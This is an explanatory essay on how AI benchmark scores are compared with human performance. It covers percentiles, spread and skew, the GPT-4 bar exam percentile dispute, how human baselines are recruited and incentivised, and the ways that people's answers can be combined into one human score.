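# Comparing AI with the full range of human performance: what average accuracy hides and how to test against the best people

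## Averages, percentiles and human baselines

Researchers usually compare artificial intelligence with people by giving both the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They most often represent human performance with one number, such as the average score of a group of volunteers or an estimate of what an expert would score. But people's abilities vary enormously, and one number cannot show where a model falls in that range. A model that outscores the average adult on a chemistry exam may still score below every working chemist. To place a model within the full human range, researchers need scores from many individuals, and they have to decide which people to count.

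### From answers to a chart

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely cited benchmarks for language models. It contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, labelled A to D. The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the researchers take the most probable one as its answer. Mean accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right, and random guessing yields 25%. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, averaged 43.9%, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is barely better than guessing.

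A human baseline is the human result on the same test the AI takes. To get one, someone has to test people or estimate how they would do, then reduce the results to one number. The technical performance chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), opens with a chart that compares AI with human baselines. It has a line for each of eleven benchmarks, covering 2012 to 2025, and a horizontal line at 100% for the human baseline. Each point is the best model's score that year divided by the human score, so a model that does 5% better than the baseline appears at 105%.

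Dividing a model's score by a human score puts eleven very different tests on one axis, but it hides which humans set the baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model reached 93% in 2025. That is about 115% of the human figure of 81.2%, which is the score of expert validators. On MMMU, which has college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and tables, the leading model in February 2026 scored 88.2%, or 99.5% of the human figure of 88.6%. The MMMU figure is the score of the best human expert, and the model would very likely exceed 100% if compared with the typical expert. The two results therefore don't show that models are well ahead of humans in science but have only just caught up on questions with images.

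Dividing a model's score by the human baseline also limits how far above that baseline the model can appear. Because no score can exceed 100%, the highest possible result is 123% of the baseline on GPQA Diamond and 113% on MMMU.

Changing the human baseline can move the same model from above human performance to below it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that crowd workers without special training, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5% on MMLU, and they estimate that experts would score 89.8%. GPT-3's score of 43.9% is 127% of the crowd workers' score but 49% of the expert estimate.

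Our World in Data uses a different scale in *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, whose data end in 2023. It puts human performance at 0 and the first AI result on each test at −100, so a model's distance above zero depends partly on how badly the first system did. Suppose people score 90% and a new model scores 95%. The new model is plotted at about +8 if the first system scored 25%, but at +50 if the first system scored 80%.

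### What "better than humans" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three claims.

- The model beats the average person, which is to say that its score is above the mean of some group.
- The model beats a stated percentage of a stated group, such as 90% of practising radiologists.
- The model beats the best individuals: the world champion, or the top scientists in a field.

Comparing an AI with the average person requires only the group's mean score. Working out what percentage of people it outperforms requires individual scores from enough members of the group. Comparing it with the best people requires them to take part, which a call for volunteers does not guarantee.

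A score's percentile is the percentage of the reference population that scores below it. The reference population is whatever group the comparison refers to, such as all adults or practising virologists. The top decile is the best-scoring 10% of that group, and the top percentile is the best-scoring 1%.

Suppose ten people take a test and score 42, 48, 55, 55, 61, 64, 70, 70, 70 and 88, and a model scores 70. The human mean is 62.3, so the model beats the average by 7.7 points. Six of the ten people scored below the model, which puts it at the 60th percentile. The best person scored 88, 18 points higher than the model.

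The other three people also scored 70, so under the definition above, the model did not beat them. Some statisticians count each tie as half a win, which moves the model to the 75th percentile. Others count everyone at or below the score, which moves it to the 90th. A press office could therefore defend any of three figures for the same result, and the highest would put the model at the edge of the top decile. Ties are common on short tests and on easy tests where many people get nearly everything right, so a percentile is hard to interpret without its rule for ties.

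### Two older benchmarks

These distinctions are not new. In 2022 a collaboration released BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it had 204 tasks and 450 contributors from 132 institutions. The organisers also had a team of human raters do the tasks, with permission to search the internet, and reported both the average rater's score and the best rater's.

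According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news account of the release, no model of the time beat the best human on any task, but the best model did beat the average human on some. On one task, multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the best model scored around 76%, the average human roughly 61% and the best human 100%, while guessing would score 25%. A chart like Stanford's would put that model at 125% of human performance if the compilers used the average human as the baseline, or 76% if they used the best. Because the best human answered every question correctly, later models can only tie that score.

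According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the successor benchmark BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater. Each task also had to have more than 100 examples and simple scoring. A model that later beat the average had therefore met the benchmark's challenge, however well the best rater performed. Models have long since done so, with the leading ones scoring near 100% on many of the tasks, and researchers have written a harder replacement for each of the 23.

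Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how experts would score on MMLU, since no one had given experts the whole test. Many of the questions came from practice material for real exams, and some of those exams have published results. For example, the benchmark's professional medicine questions come from the US Medical Licensing Examination, on which test-takers at the 95th percentile get around 87% right. The researchers used the 95th-percentile score where they could find one and made an educated guess elsewhere, which gave an overall estimate of 89.8%.

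This estimate was a sensible stopgap, but its reference population changes from subject to subject. The people who sit a medical licensing exam have little in common with those who take a high-school psychology test. Nobody is at the 95th percentile in medicine, law, physics and 54 other subjects at once, so the 89.8% is the estimated score of a committee of specialists who each answer only the questions in their own field. A model that matches it has a breadth that probably no person has, but may still trail one candidate in twenty in every exam. Some unknown part of the figure is also guesswork, which hardly affects the comparison with GPT-3, 46 points below it, but matters a good deal for a model one point above.

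Models are now in that second position. Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the long-running benchmarks on which leading systems meet or exceed the human baseline. Attention has moved to MMLU-Pro, a 2024 version with more than 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. Even on that test, the fifteen leading models all scored at least 87% in early 2026, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead at 91.2%. The comparisons that separated GPT-3 from experts in 2020, and the best models from the best raters in 2022, are now out of date.

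### The Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, but this definition doesn't specify which human. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", uses percentiles to do so. It rates systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. The performance scale starts at Level 0, for software without AI, and continues as follows.

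| Level | Performance required | Example on a narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the writing checker Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue |
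| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold |

(Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a later revision.) A general system is assigned the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging overall, but Competent on a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. Those models are now several generations old.

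The thresholds separate several meanings of "better than humans". Competent is based on the median, the score that splits the group in half, whereas most benchmarks use the mean. Expert and Exceptional are based on the percentage of people a model outperforms. Only Superhuman compares the model with the best individuals, and the step up to it is larger than the one point between 99 and 100 suggests. In a profession of 100,000 people, about 1,000 would match or outperform a model exactly at the 99th percentile.

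The word "skilled" restricts the comparison group. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on their scheme and equates AGI with the Competent level, but it omits "skilled" and describes that level as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The omission makes little difference for reading a newspaper but a large one for programming, because the median adult cannot program.

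Instead of percentiles, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a single reference point, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% by how much of this they cover. This requires much less data, but the score can't distinguish a system that just matches such an adult from one that outperforms nearly all well-educated adults.

Percentile thresholds make that distinction, but only if we know how people's scores are spread, and in 2023 that information was mostly missing. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and called their placement of example systems approximate. For example, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert, a level that requires reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That reason doesn't show that it meets the threshold, since "most people" could mean anything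 over half, and most people are not skilled illustrators. The rating may still be right, but checking it would take a sample of illustrators and a way to score their work alongside the model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) now proposes a similar approach, placing systems by the share of a large human sample they outperform.

An average cannot replace such a sample. Suppose a second group of ten people scores 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 65 and 66 on the test from the earlier example. Their mean is 62.3, the same as the first group's. The model's 70 points put it at the 60th percentile of the first group, but above everyone in the second.

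## How an average score hides a model's place among people

A model's lead over the human average isn't enough to tell how many people it beats, because that also depends on the spread and shape of the distribution of human scores. A model can score below the average and still beat most people.

### Spread

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. To compute it, take each person's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Dividing a model's lead by the standard deviation gives its z-score:

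z = (model's score − human mean) / standard deviation of human scores

If human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each z-score corresponds to a fixed percentile. A z-score of 0 is the 50th percentile, 1 is the 84th, 2 is the 98th and 3 is the 99.9th.

Suppose people average 60 on a test and a model scores 75. If the standard deviation is 15, the model's z-score is 1, and about one person in six does better. If the standard deviation is 5, the z-score is 3, and only about one person in 740 does better. A paper that reports just the two averages would describe both results as "15 points above human level".

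Real tests differ in spread by more than this. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, asked 35 language models to list ten words that differ as much as possible in meaning, and to write a plot summary for a film from its title and year. A program scored both tasks by how far apart the words were in meaning. The standard deviation of human scores was 6.58 points on the word task but only 0.87 on the summaries. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a model one point above the human mean is at the 56th percentile on the word task and the 87th on the summaries. The researchers had word-task scores from 26,585 people, enough to work out percentiles directly, but used the human mean of 80.86 as their benchmark.

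Researchers who combine many studies often express a model's lead in standard deviations, which helps, but the result can still cover a wide range. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, and reports that language models beat the average person by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations in most independent comparisons. On a normal curve, that range runs from the 69th percentile, where almost a third of people still outscore the model, to the 99.5th, where one in 200 do.

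Even these percentiles may be off, because the review's measure, Hedges' g, divides by a pooled standard deviation that mixes people's scores with the models'. Suppose a model leads the human average by 5 points, and the standard deviation is 6 for people's scores and 2 for the model's. With equal numbers of human and model scores, the pooled standard deviation is about 4.5. Dividing the lead by 4.5 puts the model at the 87th percentile, but dividing by 6, the right figure for ranking the model among people, puts it at the 80th.

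### Lopsided groups

The normal curve is only an assumption, and it fits badly when a group mixes beginners with specialists. Suppose 60% of people score 50 on a test and 40% score 95. The mean is 68, though nobody scores near it. A model that scores 60 is 8 points below the mean but beats 60% of people.

Suppose 80% of people have never studied a subject and score 40 on a test, while the other 20% are experts who score 90. The mean is 50, so a model that scores 70 is far above average but below every expert.

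| Human scores | Human mean | Model | Lead | Share of people the model beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 15 | 60 | 75 | +15 | 84% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 60 | 75 | +15 | 99.9% |
| 60% score 50, 40% score 95 | 68 | 60 | −8 | 60% |
| 80% score 40, 20% score 90 | 50 | 70 | +20 | 80% |

The model with the 20-point lead beats a smaller share of people than either of the models with a 15-point lead.

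Using the normal curve to convert z-scores to percentiles makes the problem worse. In the group with 20% experts, the standard deviation is 20, so an expert's score of 90 has a z-score of 2. On the normal curve, that is the 98th percentile, although one person in five scores 90. A model that scored 89 would trail every expert, or 20% of the group, but a paper that relied on the normal curve would report that the model beat 97% of people.

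Cantelli's inequality gives the worst case for any distribution. The share of people who score at least z standard deviations above the mean can't exceed 1/(1 + z²). This limit is a half for a z-score of 1, a fifth for 2, and a tenth for 3. The group with 20% experts sits exactly at the limit for a z-score of 2. If we know only that a model is three standard deviations above the human mean, we can be sure only that it reaches the 90th percentile, not the 99.9th. To guarantee the 99th percentile without knowing the shape of the distribution, it would have to be about ten standard deviations above the mean.

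Few real groups are that extreme, but programming contests come fairly close. Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, built a benchmark from 50 problems that the testing company Codility had set in public contests between 2011 and 2021. The contests had drawn 393,150 human submissions. Averaged over the problems, the mean human score was 23.31%, the median was 9.35% and the standard deviation was 31.08. The mean is well above the median because most submissions scored very little, while a minority scored very highly. Statisticians call this positive skew. (Meaden and colleagues describe it as a long tail of low-scoring attempts, but in a distribution with positive skew the low scores are the bulk and the high scores are the tail.)

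Applying the normal curve to these figures produces nonsense.

- It implies that 23% of submissions scored below zero, which is impossible.
- It puts a submission with the median score at the 33rd percentile, when by definition it belongs at the 50th.
- It puts the mean score at the 50th percentile, when a submission with that score beat well over half of the others.

The error also changes direction along the scale. The normal curve gives a middling program too low a percentile in COMPASS and a strong model too high a percentile in the group with 20% experts. No single adjustment can correct both errors, but anyone with hundreds of thousands of scores can avoid them by counting how many fall below the model's. On at least one COMPASS problem, the median human score was zero, so any program that scores above zero beats at least half of the submissions to that problem.

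### Counting the people a model beats

The best remedy is to plot every human score and mark the model's score on the same chart. Readers can then see whether the human scores form one cluster or two, and how many are above the model's. If there is no room for a chart, the most useful single number is the share of people the model beats, as long as the report states how ties are counted.

Researchers can also compare the model with people at several percentiles. In the group with 20% experts, the model that scores 70 leads the median person by 30 points and trails the person at the 90th percentile by 20. Its 20-point lead over the mean is a weighted average of these two gaps (80% of +30 plus 20% of −20) and is less informative than the gaps themselves.

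In an early example from radiology, *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodriguez-Ruiz et al., 2019) compared an AI system with 101 radiologists on 2,652 breast X-ray exams, 653 of which showed cancer. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen exam with cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen exam without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The system had an AUC of 0.840, against 0.814 for the average radiologist, and the paper concluded that the system was not worse than the average by more than a small margin set in advance.

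They also reported that the system had a higher AUC than 61.4% of the radiologists (62 of the 101). The other 39 did at least as well as the system. A hospital whose own radiologists are among those 39 has little reason to replace them, while one with below-average radiologists might gain a lot from the system. Comparing only the averages would lead both hospitals to the same decision. The system is long out of date, so these figures don't show how well current AI performs in radiology.

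### Hard and easy questions

Averaging over questions hides as much as averaging over people does. For example, on a test with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, we could compare a model with people whose total scores are in the top 10%.

| | Hard items | Easy items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-decile people | 40% | 98% | 69% |
| Model | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

The model scores 35 points higher than these people on the hard items and 38 points lower on the easy ones. Its total score is only slightly lower than theirs, which hides both differences. People who need help with hard problems should prefer the model, but it should not be used unsupervised for routine work that must be free of mistakes.

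The order of the totals also depends on the share of hard items, which the test's designers chose, perhaps without much thought. If 53% of the items were hard instead of 50%, the model would score 68.0% and the people 67.3%, even though neither had changed. One side can also have the better mean margin while the other wins more often, as has happened in tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

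Splitting the results by difficulty fixes this if the researchers label the items carefully. If they call an item hard because the people in the comparison got it wrong, those people's scores on the hard items will understate their ability, since some of their mistakes were slips they wouldn't repeat. The model's lead will then look larger than it is. A separate group of people should set the labels. Even then, "hard" means hard for people, which may have little to do with what is hard for a model.

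COMPASS shows how much a single score can hide. Its composite score is the average of three measures: correctness (the share of test cases a program passes), efficiency (the share of large inputs it handles within a time limit) and code quality. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, had a composite of 66.1, with 92.3 on quality, 72.2 on correctness and only 35.4 on efficiency. Its programs were tidy but often too slow, which can't be inferred from the composite alone.

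Different things can also be difficult for people and for models. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues have since extended their 2025 study, *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, to newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They gave 35 models and 75 people pairs of unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and asked for three kinds of connection. An association links the pair through a chain of facts, an analogy matches their structures, and a blend merges them into a new concept. As a group, people scored below nearly every model on all three. Blending was hardest for everyone, but the models did better at association than at analogy, while people did better at analogy. A combined score would show the models' overall lead but hide this difference. The group result also doesn't show how the best people did, and the top tenth of 75 is only seven or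 eight people.

Psychologists who study learning have long examined more than total scores. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people work out the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". Each participant sees up to five objects at a time, varying in size, colour and shape. They pick the ones that seem wudsy and then learn the right answer. The rule may be as simple as "blue" or as complicated as "the only medium-sized object in its set". The language models were given short descriptions instead of pictures.

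Researchers first asked whether any language model could do a rule-learning task at all, and then whether it learned as people do. Experiments of this kind use learning curves, typical mistakes and the relative difficulty of different rules as evidence. Across four experiments, language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier computer models of the task, which have logical concepts such as "and" and "not" built in. Total accuracy couldn't have shown whether the models learned as people do, because a learner who masters every simple rule at once and never gets a complex one may have the same total as a learner who slowly improves on all of them.

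Tasks like this are also likely to produce lopsided scores, because people who work out a rule get nearly everything right from then on, while the rest keep scoring close to chance. On a hard rule, people may therefore form two clusters, and a percentile based on the normal curve would be wrong for the same reason as in the group with 20% experts.

### A word test with 100,000 participants

One of the largest comparisons of language models with individual people uses the Divergent Association Task, which takes a few minutes and asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up each word in GloVe, a table that represents words as lists of numbers based on which words appear together in text. It then measures the similarity of each of the 21 pairs among the first seven valid words. The score is 100 times one minus the average similarity, so an average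 similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80. Most people score between 50 and 100.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used scores from 100,000 English speakers, half of them women, with equal numbers in five age groups. The participants heard about the test through news articles, social media or word of mouth and took it on its website. The main comparison covered models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, which each produced 500 lists. A wider chart included models released up to June 2025, so even the newest models tested are now well behind the best available.

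GPT-4 beat the human average and Gemini Pro roughly matched it. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, did worse than GPT-4. But no model exceeded the mean score of the top half of people, let alone that of the top tenth. The researchers took this as evidence of a persistent gap between AI and the most creative people.

A model can beat the median person and still fall below the mean of the top half, because that mean is much higher than the median, which is only the lowest score in that half. If scores are normally distributed, the mean of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, the mean of the top quarter is at the 90th, and the mean of the top tenth is at the 96th. A person who beats three quarters of the population would therefore still score below the mean of the top half. GPT-4 was in much the same position when its temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, was turned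 up high. It averaged 85.6 and beat 72% of the human scores.

Newer models have closed most of this gap, at least on this test. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) ran it on 55 models. GPT-5 averaged 89.65, Gemini 2.5 Pro 89.69 and GPT-5.4 91.72, against a human mean of 78.4 with a standard deviation of 6.4. If human scores are normally distributed, GPT-5.4 is at about the 98th percentile, and its average is slightly above the mean of the top tenth of people.

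How confident we can be in this ranking depends on which people we compare the model with. Zhuo and colleagues' 26,585 participants had a higher mean, 80.86, though the researchers scored all ten words instead of the first seven. GPT-5.4 is at about the 95th percentile of that sample, still in the top tenth but now below that group's mean. The older GPT-4 result changes even more. Its score of 85.6 beat 72% of Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' participants, but it would be at about the 86th percentile of a different sample (9,297 people, mean 78.26, standard deviation 6.73).

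In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) ranked six small open models against that sample of 9,297. With good prompts, the models averaged about the 88th percentile. The researchers then found the parts of each model that mattered more for prompts like "Surprise me" than for prompts like "Be precise". Strengthening those parts raised the average to the 94th percentile, within the top tenth of people on this task.

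However, a high score may not mean quite the same thing for a model as for a person. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' instructions ruled out specialised vocabulary, but the prompt for the 55 models did not. GPT-5.4's lists include words such as "quasar" and "antibody". A very simple program scores even higher, with an average of 94.1. It starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun least similar, on average, to those already on the list. It scores well partly because it uses the same kind of word table as the scoring. Among people, scores on the test are modestly linked to other measures of creativity, and among models they predict quality on three creative writing benchmarks. But nobody would call the simple program creative, so a place in the top 2% on this test shouldn't be read as a place among the most creative 2% of people.

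### Repeated answers from one model

Some studies report how many of a model's answers reach the human top decile, instead of where its average falls. *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, by Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, tested 14 models in February and March 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. One task, the Alternative Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a brick or a fork. A program rated the answers for originality, and the researchers ranked them against 151 people.

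Every model beat the average person, with mean percentiles between 66 and 78. Yet only 3 of 1,061 answers, or 0.28%, reached the human top decile. Haase and colleagues concluded that people are about 36 times as likely to produce such a standout idea, since 10% of people are in the top decile by definition. (With 151 people that decile is about 15 individuals, so the threshold itself is uncertain.)

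The 0.28% is a fair estimate of how likely an idea from one of these models is to be outstanding, but it doesn't show where any model ranks among people. Human scores vary mainly because some people are much better at the task than others, whereas a model's answers all come from one test-taker. If one good writer did the task a hundred times, the results would cluster around that writer's usual level, and few would look like the work of a beginner or a genius.

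Human percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation is about 29. The combined answers from all 14 models had a mean percentile of 71 and a standard deviation of only 10, so hardly any answers could reach the 90th percentile.

Ranking test-takers by their share of top-decile answers can work badly, as two imaginary models show. The first always answers at the 85th percentile, so it beats 85% of people every time but never reaches the top decile. The second gives half its answers at the 95th percentile and half at the 5th. It reaches the top decile five times as often as people do on average, but its mean is the 50th percentile. Which model is better depends on whether someone is there to discard the bad answers.

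The same reasoning helps explain a result in *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, an earlier study that used the word test. It found that models were no more creative than people on average, and that people were ahead among the very highest scores. This pattern arises when the averages are equal but people's scores vary more. Suppose people and a model both average 78, with a standard deviation of 6.4 for people and 2.1 for the model. One person in ten then scores above 86.2, compared with only about one in 20,000 of the model's answers.

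A spread of 2.1 is realistic because it is roughly the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's 120 lists in the study of 55 models. The spread is this small partly because the model keeps using the same words. At the standard temperature, 39 of its 40 lists contained "quasar", and the 400 words on those lists included only 98 different ones. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope", while the most common word among the 100,000 people, "car", appeared on 1.4% of lists. Five hundred lists from GPT-4 are therefore more like variations of one list than like lists from 500 people.

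Some models are less consistent on some tasks. On the word test, the 14 models that Haase and colleagues tested gave answers from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 averaged the 75th percentile over 100 attempts, but six of them scored below the median person. A study that asked each model only once could have reported very different results.

When a model's answers vary little in score, raising its average can take the share in the human top decile from almost none to almost all. GPT-5.4's average of 91.72 is about 5 points above the human 90th percentile, so if its scores follow a normal curve, around 99% of its lists are in the top decile. That doesn't make it ten times as good as people, just as a share of 0.28% didn't make the older models 36 times worse. Only about a fifth of its lists would reach the human top 1%.

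## Which people are tested and how their scores are combined

A percentile depends on who else took the test, and an unsuitable comparison group can move a model from the middle of the range into the top tenth. The best-known example is the bar exam, which US law graduates normally must pass to practise law.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a bar exam that many states share. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and the most common pass mark is 270. Half of the points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays.

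OpenAI gave no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish any. The figure fits a chart for the Illinois bar exam of February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected that February candidates are an unusually weak group. Most of them failed in July and are trying again, and repeaters tend to score lower than first-timers, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters.

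Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| All July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The top two rows use published charts for Illinois, whose exam was then similar to the Uniform Bar Exam but not identical. The other two are rougher, because Martínez had to assume that first-timers' scores follow a normal curve and estimate its spread from official statistics. (For the whole exam, he gives both 45 and 48 as the percentile among those who passed.)

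The last drop in GPT-4's percentile comes from excluding the people who failed. Martínez's figures imply that about 30 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, including all 30 who failed, so it outscored 32 of the 70 who passed, or 46%. Any model that passes an exam loses percentile points in the same way.

Martínez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the percentile is supposed to show how the model compares with actual lawyers. But even the people who passed had just prepared for the exam. Lawyers who passed twenty years ago might score much lower than them and still be much better lawyers.

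He also doubted the essay score, because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays reported neither using an official rubric nor having trained as bar examiners. If their grades were nine points too high, the essays would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time takers, and from the 15th to below the 5th among those who passed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first analysed GPT-4's bar exam performance reject his conclusion.

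GPT-4's skill at law matters little now that the model is several generations old, but a claim that a current model is in the top 10% can be wrong for the same reason. The mistake is easier to make when few readers know much about the comparison group. Most lawyers know that February bar candidates are weaker, yet the GPT-4 figure still spread widely.

### Recruiting people for a test

Few benchmarks use exams that thousands of people have already taken, so researchers usually recruit their own test-takers. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They assessed how researchers designed, ran and reported each baseline, using a checklist based on the AI evaluation literature and measurement theory, the study of how to design tests and interpret scores. They concluded that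 existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people and models reliably, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They should also describe the testing conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If they summarise the human scores with something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, they should justify the choice. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why a comparison wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

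Baselines of ten or so volunteers from one city are common, but they fall far short of the large human sample that Burnell and colleagues propose. If five of the ten solve a problem, the true share of similar people who could solve it might be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. When a report gives the 50% but omits the range or the city, readers may take it as an established fact about people in general.

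The choice of people matters more for some tests than others, and it matters a great deal for the bar exam. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public on abstract puzzles and found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, programming experience, mathematical background or how good they said they were at puzzles. Scores still varied considerably from person to person, so a sample can be unrepresentative in ability even if it has the right mix of jobs.

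### Pay, effort and practice

A human baseline measures how people performed under certain conditions, and they may be capable of much better. Bar candidates, for example, gain almost nothing professionally from scoring far above the pass mark, so some presumably stop studying once they expect to pass. An AI beating them by a few points is therefore less impressive than one beating people for whom every point mattered.

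Researchers use bonuses to encourage effort, but when time is limited, paying the same bonus for every problem gives participants a reason to avoid the hard ones. Chollet and colleagues paid each participant $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each puzzle solved. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, paid $115 to $140 plus $5 for each "environment", a small puzzle game that comes without instructions. Suppose a player has a 30% chance of beating a hard game in 20 minutes and an 80% chance of beating an easy one in 8 minutes. The player would earn an average of $4.50 an hour in bonuses from hard games and $30 an hour from easy ones.

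A small group of players rushed through the games and often gave up on difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions because they seemed to have misinterpreted the incentives. I think they more likely understood the incentives correctly, and less extreme versions of this behavior probably remain in the data. Excluding these players makes human performance look better than the average of everyone who took part, but any milder shortcuts by the remaining players would understate what people can do when they try.

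The definition of an attempt has a similar effect. In the *ARC-AGI-2* study, looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, while the *ARC-AGI-3* study required more than 30 actions. Someone who gives up on a puzzle after ten seconds has therefore failed it in the older study but isn't counted in the newer one.

Practice is harder to equalise than pay. Participants in both studies saw each problem for the first time, with no training beyond a short tutorial on the older study's interface. The models may have had a great deal of practice. The foundation believes that developers have, intentionally or not, trained frontier models on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into the benchmark's colours in its reasoning, though the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained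 the colour code.

The model's practice doesn't make the comparison unfair if the claim is about who solves more of these puzzles today. For a claim about who adapts better to something new, people who had also practised for a few weeks would be a more suitable comparison group, and they could well score much higher.

### Five ways to combine people's answers

Once people have taken a test, researchers can turn their answers into a human score in several ways.

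- The average individual is the mean of everyone's separate scores.
- The best individual is the highest score that any one person achieved.
- A team score comes from people who work together and submit one set of answers.
- The majority answer is the one that more than half of the people gave independently.
- The union counts a question as solved if at least one person solved it.

Suppose five people answer five questions, with the following results.

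| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 60% |
| Person B | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 40% |
| Person C | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | 40% |
| Person D | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | 40% |
| Person E | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |
| People who solved it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The average individual scores 44% and the best scores 60%. Items 1 and 2 are the only ones that more than half of the people get right, so the majority answer scores 40%. The union scores 100% because at least one person solved each item, although nobody solved more than three of the five. A model that solved four items would beat every person in the table but score 20 points below "human performance" if the researchers used the union.

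The table doesn't show how the five would do as a team. They might get everything right if E can explain items 4 and 5 to the others, but they might get only 40%, less than A scores alone, if they vote on each answer. The only way to find out is to have them work together.

The union also depends heavily on the number of people, because another person can raise it but never lower it. If each person has a probability p of solving an item, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n people solves it is

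1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 20% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 89% for ten people and 99.9% for thirty. The average stays at 20% in both cases. A benchmark's designers can therefore raise the union score by hiring more testers, even if the new testers are no better at the task.

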